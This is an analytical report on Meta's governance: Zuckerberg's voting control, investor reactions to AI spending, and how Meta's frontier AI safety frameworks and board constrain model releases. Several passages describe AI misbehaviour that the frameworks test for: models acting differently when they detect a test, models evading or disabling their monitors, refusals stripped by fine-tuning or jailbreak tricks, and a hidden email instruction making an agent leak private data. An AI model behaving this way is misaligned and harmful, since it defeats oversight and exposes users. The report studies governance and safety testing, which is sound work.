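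The simple version of this estimate assumes that Zuckerberg votes all his shares against the proposal, as the board recommends, and that every other shareholder votes too. But some don't vote, so his share of the votes cast is higher than his share of all votes. *Meta AGM Results* corrects for this by subtracting his 3.42 billion votes from the votes cast in 2026.

| 2026 proposal | Reported support | Simple estimate (divide by 39%) | Estimate from votes cast |
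|---|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executives' pay | 27.1% | 69% | 87.3% |
| End the dual-class structure | 26.5% | 68% | 85.2% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 52% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 26% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 17% | 21.3% |

The newsletter's figures imply that shareholders cast about 88% of all possible votes on the dual-class proposal. Zuckerberg's 60.8% of all possible votes was therefore about 69% of the votes cast. Everyone else cast the other 31%, and 26.5% is about 85% of that share.

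The second estimate is better, but it still counts employees and the other directors as outsiders, and it depends on Zuckerberg having voted against every proposal. People outside Meta can't check how he voted because the company does not publish results by share class. A proposal to make it do so won 17.13% of the vote in 2024, according to PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*. The Illinois state treasurer urged shareholders to support a similar proposal in 2026 (Frerichs, 2026). Meta's board opposed that proposal, saying the company already disclosed enough about its share structure.

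On either estimate, most outside shareholders wanted to end Zuckerberg's extra votes, but neither AI proposal came close to a majority among them. By the newsletter's second method, about 79% of them voted to re-elect him to the board in 2026. The only director who got less than half of their votes was John Elkann, with 44.6%, and he had missed more than a quarter of his board and committee meetings in 2025. These votes give no reason to think that outside shareholders would have stopped a release if they could have.

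### Did the board use its power over releases?

No public evidence shows that Meta's board approved, delayed or blocked the release of any model before August 2026. The company's rules did not clearly require a board vote. Its governance guidelines describe the board as an "adviser" to management that also monitors performance and approves significant transactions. Releasing a model as a free download may not count as a significant transaction.

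The directors had opportunities to discuss releases. The full board met eight times in 2025. Kimmitt wrote in his letter to shareholders in Meta's 2026 proxy statement that the directors had overseen the company's AI strategy, including "the development of frontier models". The audit and privacy committee was responsible for checking that generative AI products complied with the rules, and a new risk and strategy committee reviewed technology and product plans. The proxy statement gives neither committee a specific duty to approve model releases.

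As with LLaMA and Llama 2, directors may have raised objections in private. Zuckerberg may also have dropped or changed some plans because he expected them to object.

The board had the legal authority to stop every release from LLaMA to Muse Spark, but Zuckerberg could remove its members. Meta first announced a specific role for independent directors in model releases in August 2026, when it promised a board committee that would approve its safety criteria.

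## Did voting control protect Meta's AI strategy from investors?

Meta's shares fell sharply in October 2022, April 2024, October 2025 and October 2026, each time just after the company told investors how much it planned to spend. Zuckerberg cut his spending plans after the first fall but spent more after the second and third, and nobody could remove him for it.

Zuckerberg's voting majority protected his job, but Meta still needed money for data centres. As long as its advertising business paid for them, he did not need investors' money and could disregard their complaints. By late 2026 Meta's spending had outgrown its cash, so investors' opinions mattered more, even though he still had a voting majority.

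### What a founder's control is supposed to do

Legal scholars disagree about whether outside shareholders gain or lose when a founder cannot be dismissed. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani (2016) defend founder control, arguing that founders want it mainly to carry out their vision in their own way. They define vision as any strategy that the founder "genuinely believes will produce an above-market rate of return". Investors may not share that belief, and the founder may be unable to prove it to them until the strategy has had time to work.

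Suppose a plan costs $30 million and will bring in $100 million if it succeeds. The founder thinks it has a 60% chance, so she expects a gain of $30 million. Investors think it has a 20% chance, so they expect a loss of $10 million. If they can dismiss her, they will stop the plan halfway. Otherwise it goes ahead, and any profit is divided equally among all the shares, including theirs. Goshen and Hamdani conclude that founders keep control to make the company worth more, and that the law should protect their freedom to pursue such plans as well as protecting other shareholders from founders who take the company's money for themselves.

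The argument depends on the founder's estimate of 60% being better than the investors' 20%. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, accept that the founder's judgment may be better when a company first sells shares to the public, but doubt that it stays better for decades. The market changes, and the person who understood it best in one period may not in the next. Founders also tend to sell shares over time while keeping their votes, so they bear less and less of the cost of their mistakes.

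A founder who owns a fraction *a* of a company bears *a* × *L* of the loss when a project destroys value *L*. If the project also gives the founder a personal benefit worth *B*, such as fame or the pleasure of building it, the founder gains from going ahead whenever *B* is greater than *a* × *L*. Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta, so a project that destroyed $10 billion of value would cost him about $1.34 billion and the other shareholders about $8.66 billion. When the company went public in 2012, he owned more than a fifth of it and would have borne more than $2 billion of the same loss.

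Zuckerberg's stake is still worth an enormous amount. Dina (2026) reported in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* that the shares he could sell immediately under the plan were worth about $23.8 billion. Those are a tenth of what he would own, so his whole stake would be worth about $238 billion. That gives him good reason to avoid wasting Meta's money. But because he already has more than he could ever spend, he may also care more about what he builds than about making a few billion more.

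Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that dual-class structures should expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them. Facebook went public in May 2012. Under a ten-year limit, its outside shareholders would have voted on Zuckerberg's control in spring 2022, a few months after the shares lost a quarter of their value in one day. Under a fifteen-year limit, they would vote in May 2027.

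### What happens to dual-class companies as they age

The available studies mostly support the view that control becomes less valuable with time. *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), by Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, covers 157 companies that went public with dual-class shares over about fifteen years. Seventy-one of them had set a date or condition for ending the arrangement. Seven or more years after going public, the companies with no such limit traded at a significant discount to the others.

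Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class American companies with similar single-class ones between 1980 and 2015. The dual-class companies were valued more highly at first, but on average that advantage disappeared within six to nine years. Investors seem willing to pay for a founder's vision early on, but less willing later.

Neither result proves that control causes the decline. Founders who agree to a time limit may differ in other ways from those who refuse one, and perhaps run better companies. Averages are also a poor guide to an exceptional company, and Meta's shares have risen more than tenfold since 2012.

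Hamdani and Kastiel, who had argued opposite positions, later wrote *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) together. They find that celebrated chief executives have great power over directors even without special voting rights, because directors believe nobody else could do the job. Zuckerberg might therefore have kept his position through some bad quarters with ordinary shares. But this power depends on success, so it would have been weakest when he needed it most, after a collapse in the share price.

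Investors who oppose a founder can also be wrong. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder may expose a company to excessive risk by pursuing a costly vision that increases his personal impact. It also warns that activist hedge funds have their own reasons to gamble, because their managers keep part of any profit.

Both theories predict that Meta would make long, unprofitable bets and change course quickly when its founder changed his mind, so seeing it do those things doesn't help to choose between them. The better test is what happened to the bets that investors disliked. If Goshen and Hamdani are right about Zuckerberg, he should have held on to projects that later paid off, whereas if Bebchuk and Kastiel are right, he should have been slow to give up the ones that didn't.

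### Zuckerberg on why he was never fired

In July 2019, Zuckerberg told employees at a private meeting that without voting control "there were several points where I would've been fired", according to a transcript obtained by The Verge and quoted in City AM's *Mark Zuckerberg says control over Facebook prevented him being fired*. His examples included his refusal to sell Facebook to Yahoo for $1 billion in 2006 and a day in 2018 when Facebook reported its results and lost more than $100 billion in market value, according to Business Insider.

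He had made a similar argument three years earlier, when he asked investors to accept non-voting shares. Fortune (2016) reported that he also cited Yahoo's offer then, and that he said control had let him buy Instagram for $1 billion and delay advertising on mobile phones until the product was good enough. Boardroom Alpha, a corporate governance data company, notes that Meta's managers still defend the share structure by saying it allows a long-term focus.

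The 2019 remark is more convincing because Zuckerberg was talking to staff and had nothing to sell them. Yahoo's offer and Instagram are also real cases of what Goshen and Hamdani describe, a founder seeing value that others doubted. But he chose the examples, and every decision among them turned out well. He did not mention any time when control had let him persist with a mistake.

### The metaverse and Altimeter's letter

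The first severe test of Zuckerberg's voting control began in February 2022, when Meta lost roughly a third of its value in a week after reporting weak user growth and a $10 billion annual loss at Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Axios' *King Mark's unshakeable reign* (2022) pointed out that other chief executives had resigned or faced revolts after disasters of this size, whereas Zuckerberg had become poorer but kept all his power.

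By 24 October, Meta's shares were down more than 60% for the year. That day Brad Gerstner, head of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter to Zuckerberg. According to Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending*, he wanted Meta to cut staff costs by 20%, cut annual capital spending of about $30 billion by at least $5 billion, and spend no more than $5 billion a year on Reality Labs and the metaverse, Zuckerberg's plan for shared virtual worlds. Capital spending is money for long-lasting assets, which at Meta are mostly data centres and their chips.

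Gerstner's complaint was about the metaverse rather than AI. He said that "people are confused by what the metaverse even means", and wanted less of it so that investors could concentrate on Meta's main business and "the breakthroughs in AI", according to Payment Expert's *Time to get fit* (2022). Altimeter owned well under 1% of Meta, and no coalition of shareholders could outvote Zuckerberg, so he risked only embarrassment and a lower share price if he ignored the letter.

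Two days later Meta forecast capital spending of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter. Zuckerberg then conceded much of what Gerstner had asked for. On 9 November he laid off 11,000 people, about 13% of the staff. In February 2023 he announced a "year of efficiency" and a lower spending forecast, and in March he said Meta would cut another 10,000 jobs. Meta ended 2023 with 22% fewer employees than a year earlier. Its capital spending for the year was about $28 billion, down from $32 billion, and its shares almost tripled.

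It is hard to say how much of this was Gerstner's doing. Zuckerberg blamed himself for assuming that the pandemic's boom in online business would last. Amazon and Microsoft, which had no controlling shareholder, also laid off thousands of people that winter. But the fall in the share price affected Zuckerberg directly. Botros (2022) put the drop in his wealth at over $70 billion in the year since he renamed the company. Although nobody could dismiss him, Zuckerberg changed part of his plans within months, faster than Bebchuk and Kastiel's theory would suggest.

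Zuckerberg did not correct the part he cared about most, Reality Labs. The division lost $16 billion in 2023, $18 billion in 2024 and $19 billion in 2025, or about $53 billion in three years, against the $15 billion that Gerstner's limit would have allowed. Meta did not announce a substantial shift of money away from the division until October 2026, when, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, it said that it would move investment out of Reality Labs to help pay for its AI work. Smart glasses may yet earn some of the losses back, but as a bet on virtual worlds, the spending fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's account of slow correction very well.

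Another of Zuckerberg's unpopular purchases in 2022, a large order of graphics chips, proved very useful. He told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta had been short of chips when it was trying to catch up with TikTok's video recommendations, so he ordered enough for that job and then doubled the order in case something else came along. The chips arrived in time to train Llama. This is probably the best evidence that freedom from investors helped Meta's AI strategy, but two facts weaken it. Zuckerberg did not claim to have foreseen the demand for language models, and Meta's capital spending in 2023 was only about $3 billion above Gerstner's target. A chief executive who had met that target exactly could still have bought many of the chips.

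### Three falls over AI spending

From 2024, the argument was about AI itself. The table shows what Meta told investors about its capital spending before each of the four falls, and what the company did after each one.

| Results published | Capital spending forecast | Change in share price | What Meta then spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2022 | $34–39 billion for 2023 | Down about 25% | $28 billion |
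| 24 April 2024 | $35–40 billion for 2024, raised from $30–37 billion | Down about 11% | $39 billion |
| 29 October 2025 | $70–72 billion for 2025, with a bigger increase to follow in 2026 | Down about 11% | $72 billion |
| 21 October 2026 | $135–145 billion for 2026, raised from $130–145 billion | Down almost 7% | Not yet reported |

The April 2024 fall came six days after Meta released the first Llama 3 models. Zuckerberg asked investors to be patient, telling them that the new AI products would take years to become profitable businesses and that Meta's shares had often been volatile while it spent on products that did not yet earn money. Meta spent close to the top of its new forecast, and by the summer the shares had passed their price before the fall. This time shareholders gained from Zuckerberg's persistence, at least in the short run, as Goshen and Hamdani would predict. However,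 most of the recovery reflected advertising revenue. Meta said AI was improving its advertisements, but the systems that choose which ones to show are largely separate from Llama.

The October 2025 fall was bigger in dollars. A shareholder resolution posted by PRI put the loss at $214 billion and attributed it to "investor alarm over uncontrolled AI spending". A one-off tax charge of almost $16 billion also reduced the quarter's profit, but most analysts concentrated on the spending. By then Llama 4 had disappointed developers, and Meta had no leading model despite the money it had spent.

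Three months later Zuckerberg forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, far more than the plans that had frightened investors in October. The shares rose about 10%, because Meta also forecast much faster revenue growth. Investors would evidently accept very large spending if they could see income to match. In an October 2026 note quoted by Gerut, Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders.

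That month's results were mixed. Revenue was up 26% on the year before and the Muse agent was popular, but quarterly capital spending had risen from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion in a year. The shares rose more than 5% in evening trading, then dropped nearly 7%. Caixin's *Meta股价大跌近7% 资本支出增长阴影盖过智能体火热* (2026) blamed the drop on the growth in capital spending and said it had wiped out the gains Muse had brought since September. Other bad news may have contributed. Hours before the results, a judge in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and Meta announced the plan for non-voting shares on the same day.

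Across the three AI falls, Zuckerberg behaved as if he could tolerate investors' displeasure. It is still uncertain whether he was right to do so, because only the 2024 spending is old enough to judge, and the largest sums have gone into data centres that will take years to earn back their cost, if they do.

### Did investors object to publishing the weights?

No major investor appears to have publicly opposed Meta's release of model weights. Gerstner's letter came four months before the first LLaMA. The 2025 complaints were about the size of the AI budget. The resolution that PRI posted was also about the budget, as well as fines and failures of oversight. Some investors may have objected to the releases in private, but large shareholders who disliked the metaverse said so publicly, and they would probably have done the same if they had objected to Llama.

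Investors did have questions. On a call about Meta's results in February 2024, Zuckerberg acknowledged that some people wondered how the company benefited from giving away the product of so much research and computing power. He explained the commercial case, which he later made at greater length in his July letter. Such questions are much milder than a request that Meta stop releasing its models openly.

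Investors had little reason to fight about openness, because publishing a model adds almost nothing to the cost of making it. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that is $60 million to $90 million, or about 0.2% of Meta's capital spending in 2024. Failed experiments and salaries would make the total several times higher, but Meta would have paid for those whether or not it published the weights. Publishing them meant giving up potential income from selling access, but in 2024 that income was hypothetical.

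Voting control protected the spending that produced Meta's models, but open release needed no protection because investors weren't objecting to it. A chief executive with ordinary shares could probably have published Llama 2 and 3 without shareholder opposition, but might have struggled to double capital spending after Meta's share price fell in October 2025.

Pressure over spending may still have pushed Meta towards closed models indirectly. Investors were asking when $72 billion would start to earn money, and access to a closed model is one of the few things an AI laboratory can sell quickly. The timing only partly fits this explanation. Wang and his colleagues were discussing a closed model by July 2025, three months before the October fall, so the fall cannot have prompted the idea. But investors had been asking about returns since at least April 2024, and Meta's leaders would have known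 that investors would welcome a paid interface. Nobody at Meta has said that investor pressure influenced the decision to keep Muse Spark closed.

### How investors can still put pressure on Meta

Until recently Meta could pay for its AI plans itself. In 2024 it had about $52 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026 the figure was minus $2.1 billion, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier. A company in that position has to spend less, borrow, or sell shares. Gerut reports that Meta had already decided in late 2025 that it would need outside capital.

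Lenders have been more relaxed than shareholders. On 30 October 2025, the day its shares fell 11%, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds, and investors placed orders for about four times that amount. Bondholders get a fixed return and only need Meta to stay solvent, so they worry less about whether an AI model will make money. But lenders can restrain Meta more as its debt grows. Each extra percentage point of interest on $100 billion of debt costs $1 billion a year, which Meta can easily afford. If Meta owed several hundred billion dollars with cash flow already negative, lenders could demand much higher rates or refuse to lend more.

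Shareholders have more influence over the price of new shares than over who runs the company. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta was considering raising tens of billions of dollars by selling stock, and the shares fell 5.5% in a day to $593, according to Oninvest's *Meta wants to raise tens of billions by selling shares*. A Meta spokesperson called the report "pure rumor". To raise $50 billion, Meta would have to sell about 84 million shares at $593 each, or 125 million at $400. At the lower price, every existing shareholder, including Zuckerberg, would end up owning a smaller part of the company.

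The directors who negotiated the non-voting shares were worried about competition for investors' money. In the passage of Meta's filing that Rijo quotes, they wrote that Meta had enough capital for its current needs but should raise more "before competitors saturate various funding options". They named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies already raising capital. Investors who can choose among several AI companies can ask for better terms or buy shares in a company whose founder they trust more.

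Employees are also investors, because Meta pays them partly in shares. The company fixes the number of shares when it makes a grant and hands them over in stages, so a falling share price cuts employees' pay. A grant worth $200,000 at the start of 2022 would have been worth about $72,000 by the end of that year. Meta can make up the difference with extra shares or risk losing staff to rivals, and AI researchers get plenty of offers.

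Paying staff in shares also dilutes Zuckerberg's voting control. Gerut puts Meta's share-based pay at $21 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or about $28 billion a year. At $600 a share, that would be roughly 47 million new Class A shares a year, enough to reduce his voting power by about half a percentage point. At $300 a share, both figures would double. The true numbers are lower because Meta withholds some shares to cover employees' taxes. Buybacks used to cancel out this dilution, but Meta has made none for four quarters because it wants the cash for AI.

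At this rate Zuckerberg would keep his voting majority for more than fifteen years, so staff pay alone does not threaten it. A very large share sale could, and he had refused to support one. His control had protected Meta's AI spending from investors, but his wish to keep it was now limiting how the company could fund that spending.

The non-voting shares were meant to remove that limit, but for now they have made Meta more dependent on investors' goodwill. According to the complaint that Dina describes, Zuckerberg first asked for 20 new shares for each existing one, which the committee called "excessive". Under the final plan shareholders get one, and any later distributions will depend on what Meta's *Information Statement Pursuant to Section 14(c)* (2026) calls "extraordinary stock price targets", which gives Zuckerberg another reason to care about the share price.

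In November 2026 Meta said it would not issue the new shares until the shareholders' lawsuit was over, according to Sing Tao Daily's *Meta遇法律訴訟 暫停發行新股票* (2026). If the court delays or blocks the plan, Meta will have to find the money for AI elsewhere, and selling ordinary voting shares is still the option Zuckerberg likes least.

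## Do Meta's safety rules and new board committee limit Zuckerberg?

By the summer of 2026, neither investors nor Meta's directors had publicly tried to stop the release of a model. The most detailed rules on releases are in a framework that Meta itself has published since February 2025. It lists the dangers the company tests for and what the company will do if it finds them. In August 2026, Zuckerberg promised that the independent directors would help set the criteria.

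Meta can rewrite these safety rules and has done so more than once. The rules could still limit Zuckerberg if he faced consequences for breaking them, or if the people who judge a model could refuse him.

### The framework of February 2025

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other AI companies promised to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Meta set out how it would do this in its Frontier AI Framework, published on 3 February 2025.

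For the framework, Meta chose outcomes it wanted to prevent, described threat scenarios (chains of events that could lead to them), and then tested whether a model would help someone carry one out. In computer security, the outcomes were an automated break-in at a large, well-protected company, the automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud large enough to do widespread economic damage. The other outcomes ranged from unskilled people making known chemical and biological weapons to experts developing new ones.

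Meta then gave each model one of three risk levels. A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario and Meta could not reduce that risk in the planned release. Meta would stop developing such a model. A high-risk model gave significant help towards a scenario without making it possible, and Meta would not release it. Meta could release a moderate-risk model, with or without the weights.

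Both bans were conditional. Meta could release a high-risk model after adding safeguards that reduced the risk to moderate, and could resume work on a critical one after finding adequate safeguards. A leadership team made the final decision, but the framework did not name its members.

The framework also covered fewer models than its title suggests. It defined frontier AI as models "that exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this definition left out any model that only matched the best existing ones, probably including Llama 4, which Meta released two months later.

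### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta replaced the framework on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the new version as more rigorous, and in some respects it is. The table compares the old levels with those in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
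| Critical | Model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk: continue only with sufficient safeguards |
| High | Model gives significant help towards a scenario: do not release | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario: release only with safeguards that cut the risk to moderate |
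| Moderate or lower | No significant help: release | No substantial contribution: release |

Meta made it easier for a model to count as dangerous. A model now only has to "substantially contribute" to the outcome, which means being a material factor in it, rather than "uniquely enable" it, which means being essential. The first computer security scenario also became easier to meet, because the target now has security typical of its kind rather than the best-practice security assumed in the 2025 version.

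At the same time, Meta softened the consequences of a bad rating. A day before a major launch, it replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it looks because the 2025 bans already had exceptions. But the old instruction to stop meant that whoever wanted to continue had to justify it.

One of the new rules looks contradictory. A model can be critical because Meta cannot make the planned release safe, yet Meta may proceed if it makes the release safe. Meta could most obviously resolve this by planning a different kind of release, such as one that keeps the weights on its own servers. The rules are therefore more likely to make Meta keep a dangerous model closed, in which case it can sell the model, than to stop the model altogether.

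The new framework also covers loss of control, which Meta defines as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way to regain it. Meta tests for two warning signs. The first is that Meta can no longer judge a model's safety before release, perhaps because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The second is that a model can evade or disable the systems that monitor it.

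Meta also widened its definition of frontier AI. It now includes any model that is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in any of the three risk areas, or that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The capability criterion probably matters more. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token. At that rate, a model with 42 billion active weights, like Muse Spark Open, would need about 400 trillion tokens of text to reach 10^26, whereas Llama 3.1 used about 15 trillion. Later stages of training also count toward the threshold, so the model could reach it with less text.

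### Alexandr Wang's several jobs

The April framework assigns decisions to Wang, the chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk, who works under him. They set each model's risk level before safeguards are added. Once the safeguards are in place, they can ask for more tests, demand further improvements or approve the release, but no model can be released without Wang's approval. They also confirm any change to the framework.

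Wang also runs the laboratory that builds the models, so he has launch dates to meet, and a low risk rating makes them easier to meet. As a precaution, Meta keeps certain tests from the teams that train its models, to make it harder for them to train for those tests. A separate internal group reviews risk management, and Meta says it will protect employees who report violations. Their reports go to that group, but also to Wang and the director of alignment and risk, which is a problem if the complaint is about either of them.

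The framework gives the board only general oversight of product and regulatory compliance, and it does not mention the chief executive. Zuckerberg can still make the decision, because Wang works for him. He could overrule Wang, replace him or tell him to revise the framework. Zuckerberg would have reason to take Wang's refusal seriously if Wang were willing to resign over it, because he paid a great deal to recruit Wang, but the rules do not make a refusal final.

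### How a model gets its rating

Meta begins with fairly simple tests and goes on to harder ones if a model does well. In computer security, the simple tests are puzzles in which the model must break into a single weakly defended machine. Meta gives the model ten attempts. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back that release until the model has tried more realistic tasks, such as getting through a company network with standard defences.

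Allowing ten attempts makes this alarm sensitive. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a puzzle in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 75% when *p* is only about 13%. A model can therefore set off the alarm even if it fails most attempts, which is sensible because an attacker can also keep trying.

The example Meta gives for biological weapons is more lenient. Before releasing a model above the moderate level, Meta would want it to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology questions. When testers use a typical collection of tricks to get past the refusals, the minimum drops to 40%, so a model could meet the standard and still give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models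 or riskier releases.

Meta has no fixed list of tests for every model. It correctly says that the science is young and that old tests soon become too easy. The lack of a fixed list also gives the people who want to release a model some choice over how to measure its dangers. An outsider can find out afterwards which tests Meta used, but would have trouble showing that it should have used others.

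### Harder tests for open weights

Meta judges a model together with how it plans to release it, so the same model can be acceptable as a closed product but too dangerous to publish. In April, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for Muse Spark inside the Meta AI assistant, but that finding did not automatically cover publishing the model's weights.

For a closed model, Meta assumes an attacker can only send it messages. For open weights, it also considers someone who trains the model further, as Gade and colleagues did with Llama 2. Meta's testers are supposed to do this first, by fine-tuning the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the most an attacker could get it to do, and to test versions that don't refuse requests.

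This is the right test for open weights, because Meta's filters, limits on use and monitoring don't apply to downloaded copies. If the fine-tuned model still can't contribute much to a threat scenario, Meta doesn't have to rely on those safeguards. If it can, Meta would need safeguards within the weights that survive further training, and nobody has shown how to make those reliable.

Under the framework, changing a model from closed to open release is also a reason to update its safety report. Meta made this change with Muse Spark 1.2 in October 2026.

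### The decision to publish Muse Spark Open

By then, Meta had released the much smaller Muse Glimmer. According to the trade publication Verdict, Meta evaluated it under the April framework and judged it suitable for open-weight release in every relevant risk category. For Muse Spark Open, Meta used a successor called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

The launch post briefly describes the successor, which covers the most severe risks and sets thresholds a model must meet before release. After the extra safety training, Meta found "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and concluded that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds. Meta put detailed results in a model card, a document that accompanies the weights, and left the full evaluation report for later.

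Meta does not specify in its launch post whether Muse Spark Open passed because it lacked dangerous abilities even after fine-tuning or because its extra training made it refuse dangerous requests. A lack of dangerous abilities would be a good reason to publish the weights, but refusals would be a weak one unless they survived an attempt to remove them. The phrase "strong safeguards" suggests that refusals played some part, although Meta may also have established that the model lacked dangerous abilities.

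The order of events also limited what outsiders could do. By the time the full report came out, thousands of people might already have had the weights, so the report could explain a mistake in the evaluation but not undo it. Directors who wanted to check the decision would have needed to see the evidence before 15 October.

### Muse Wonder and the case for keeping it closed

Three days before it published Muse Spark Open, Meta launched the stronger Muse Wonder as a closed model. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Meta could not rule out that Wonder, without safeguards, reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in that area, as well as in computer security and loss of control.

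The finding lends some support to Wang's remark that Meta keeps its most advanced models closed partly for security. If any of Wonder's safeguards are filters on Meta's servers, as some of Muse Spark's were, publishing the weights would remove them. Under the April rules, Meta would then have to show that the remaining protections could withstand fine-tuning. Wonder is therefore the most likely example of a model that safety rules kept from open release, but Meta has not said that this finding was the reason.

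Meta also had a commercial reason to keep the model closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced that developers could use the model through its interface on the day of the launch. A rule that requires a company to keep its best model closed constrains it little if it wants to sell access anyway. The rules would face a harder test if they required Zuckerberg to hold back a model he badly wanted to publish or a product he wanted to sell.

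In September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in its existing reasoning modes but held back a mode that let the model think for longer until the company had finished more safety tests (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). The precaution made sense because more thinking can make a model more capable. The delay affected one feature and Meta expected it to be short, but it shows that safety testing could hold up something customers would have paid for.

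### What Zuckerberg promised the directors

In his August 2026 essay, published by Meta, Zuckerberg wrote that it was not in his interest, Meta's or the world's for him or anyone else to be "a sole decision-maker" on the use of superintelligence. He said Meta would therefore have its "independent board of directors" approve the safety standards for releases and check whether each model met them. He encouraged other companies to do something similar and thought an industry-wide version would be useful.

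The essay does not mention a committee, although directors would usually use one for such detailed work. Zuckerberg chairs the board and has a vote on it, so he could take part if the full board approved the criteria, whereas a committee of independent directors could meet without him. He also did not specify who would serve, whether they could hire their own experts, or whether they would review a model before or after release.

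Directors who can approve release criteria can't necessarily veto a model. Suppose they approve a rule that Meta may publish a model's weights only if the model stays at moderate risk after fine-tuning. Wang's staff rate a new model moderate and prepare to publish it. The directors can check whether the staff followed the rule. But if they think the tests missed something, or dislike the release for another reason, the essay gives them no explicit right to stop it. They could tighten the criteria for the next model, but this one's weights would already be public.

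The directors need to finish reviewing an open-weight model before anyone can download it. OpenAI has been more explicit than Meta about its board's power to delay a release. In 2024 it announced that the board's safety and security committee could delay a release until any safety concerns were resolved.

Meta's board could already forbid a release by majority vote, so Zuckerberg's promise gives it little new legal power. But the promise could change what directors know and do. A formal task would require them to read the criteria, ask how each model met them and record their conclusions, when they could otherwise leave a technical question to management. Shareholders who later sued could usually obtain the minutes, and a director would find it harder to claim ignorance of a problem the board was responsible for checking for.

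Meta had an obvious chance to show how the arrangement worked when it launched Muse Spark Open, its largest open release, two months after the essay. In its launch post, Meta said the model met the framework's thresholds but did not mention the directors or whether they had approved those thresholds.

### Can directors refuse the man who elects them?

Technology journalist Alex Heath and others have pointed out the plan's basic weakness, which is that Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board. If the directors approve criteria he finds too strict, he can replace them with people who will relax the criteria. He may not have to replace anyone, because directors who want to stay know they need his votes.

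Zuckerberg has created an independent body before, Meta's Oversight Board, which in 2020 began hearing appeals about posts that Facebook and Instagram had removed or left up. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its advice on general policy does not, so Zuckerberg keeps control of the policies. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first getting the board's approval. The board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily. The new plan gives Meta's directors a say in the safety policy but does not make clear what power they have over individual models.

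The best reply to Heath is that directors have some independence from Zuckerberg, because they have legal duties to the company and reputations outside it, and most of them don't need the job. A director could refuse to approve the criteria, vote against a release or resign. Meta would have to disclose a resignation in protest, so Zuckerberg would have to replace the director publicly while explaining why he wanted to release the model.

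Zuckerberg also made it more embarrassing to ignore a review when he promised one. Before August 2026, he could present a release as an ordinary product decision. He has since written that no one person should decide alone, and critics would quote him if he removed a director for disagreeing with him.

This gives the directors real influence, but only in serious cases. Few people would resign over a choice between two tests or a disputed rating, and management can settle many release decisions through choices like these. Directors also need good evidence to refuse a release with confidence. If all their information comes from Wang's staff, they will usually be told that a model meets the criteria and have no evidence to challenge that conclusion. Having their own experts may matter more here than having votes.

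### The delay of Muse

The delay of Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, is one test of whether safety concerns can override Zuckerberg's timetable. He has said that safety and security work delayed it by several months, which fits Wang's account of the long effort to make the prototype reliable.

An agent of this kind needs safety work because it may read messages, handle private documents and act on its user's behalf. A hidden instruction in an email could make it send private information to a stranger, and a misunderstanding could cause trouble that the user can't undo. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the product's inner workings so that people can judge how much to trust it. Tarek Sheasha is a software engineer and vice president at MSL, so this is the company's own account.

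In his August essay, Zuckerberg stressed the value of even a two-month lead and wrote that delaying American models by a month could add significant risk to the country's leadership in AI. He nevertheless accepted a longer delay for a product he cared about a great deal, which is hard to explain as a mere gesture.

But he had strong commercial reasons to wait. Few people would give an agent access to their email if it had already leaked somebody else's, and Meta has a poor reputation for privacy. As far as anyone outside Meta knows, Zuckerberg could also end the delay whenever he chose. No director or regulator has claimed to have imposed it. The episode is evidence that he will delay a product when a failure would hurt Meta. Open weights are a different problem because the victims of a misused model may have no connection to the company and may never know which model the attacker used.

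### A model that got out during testing

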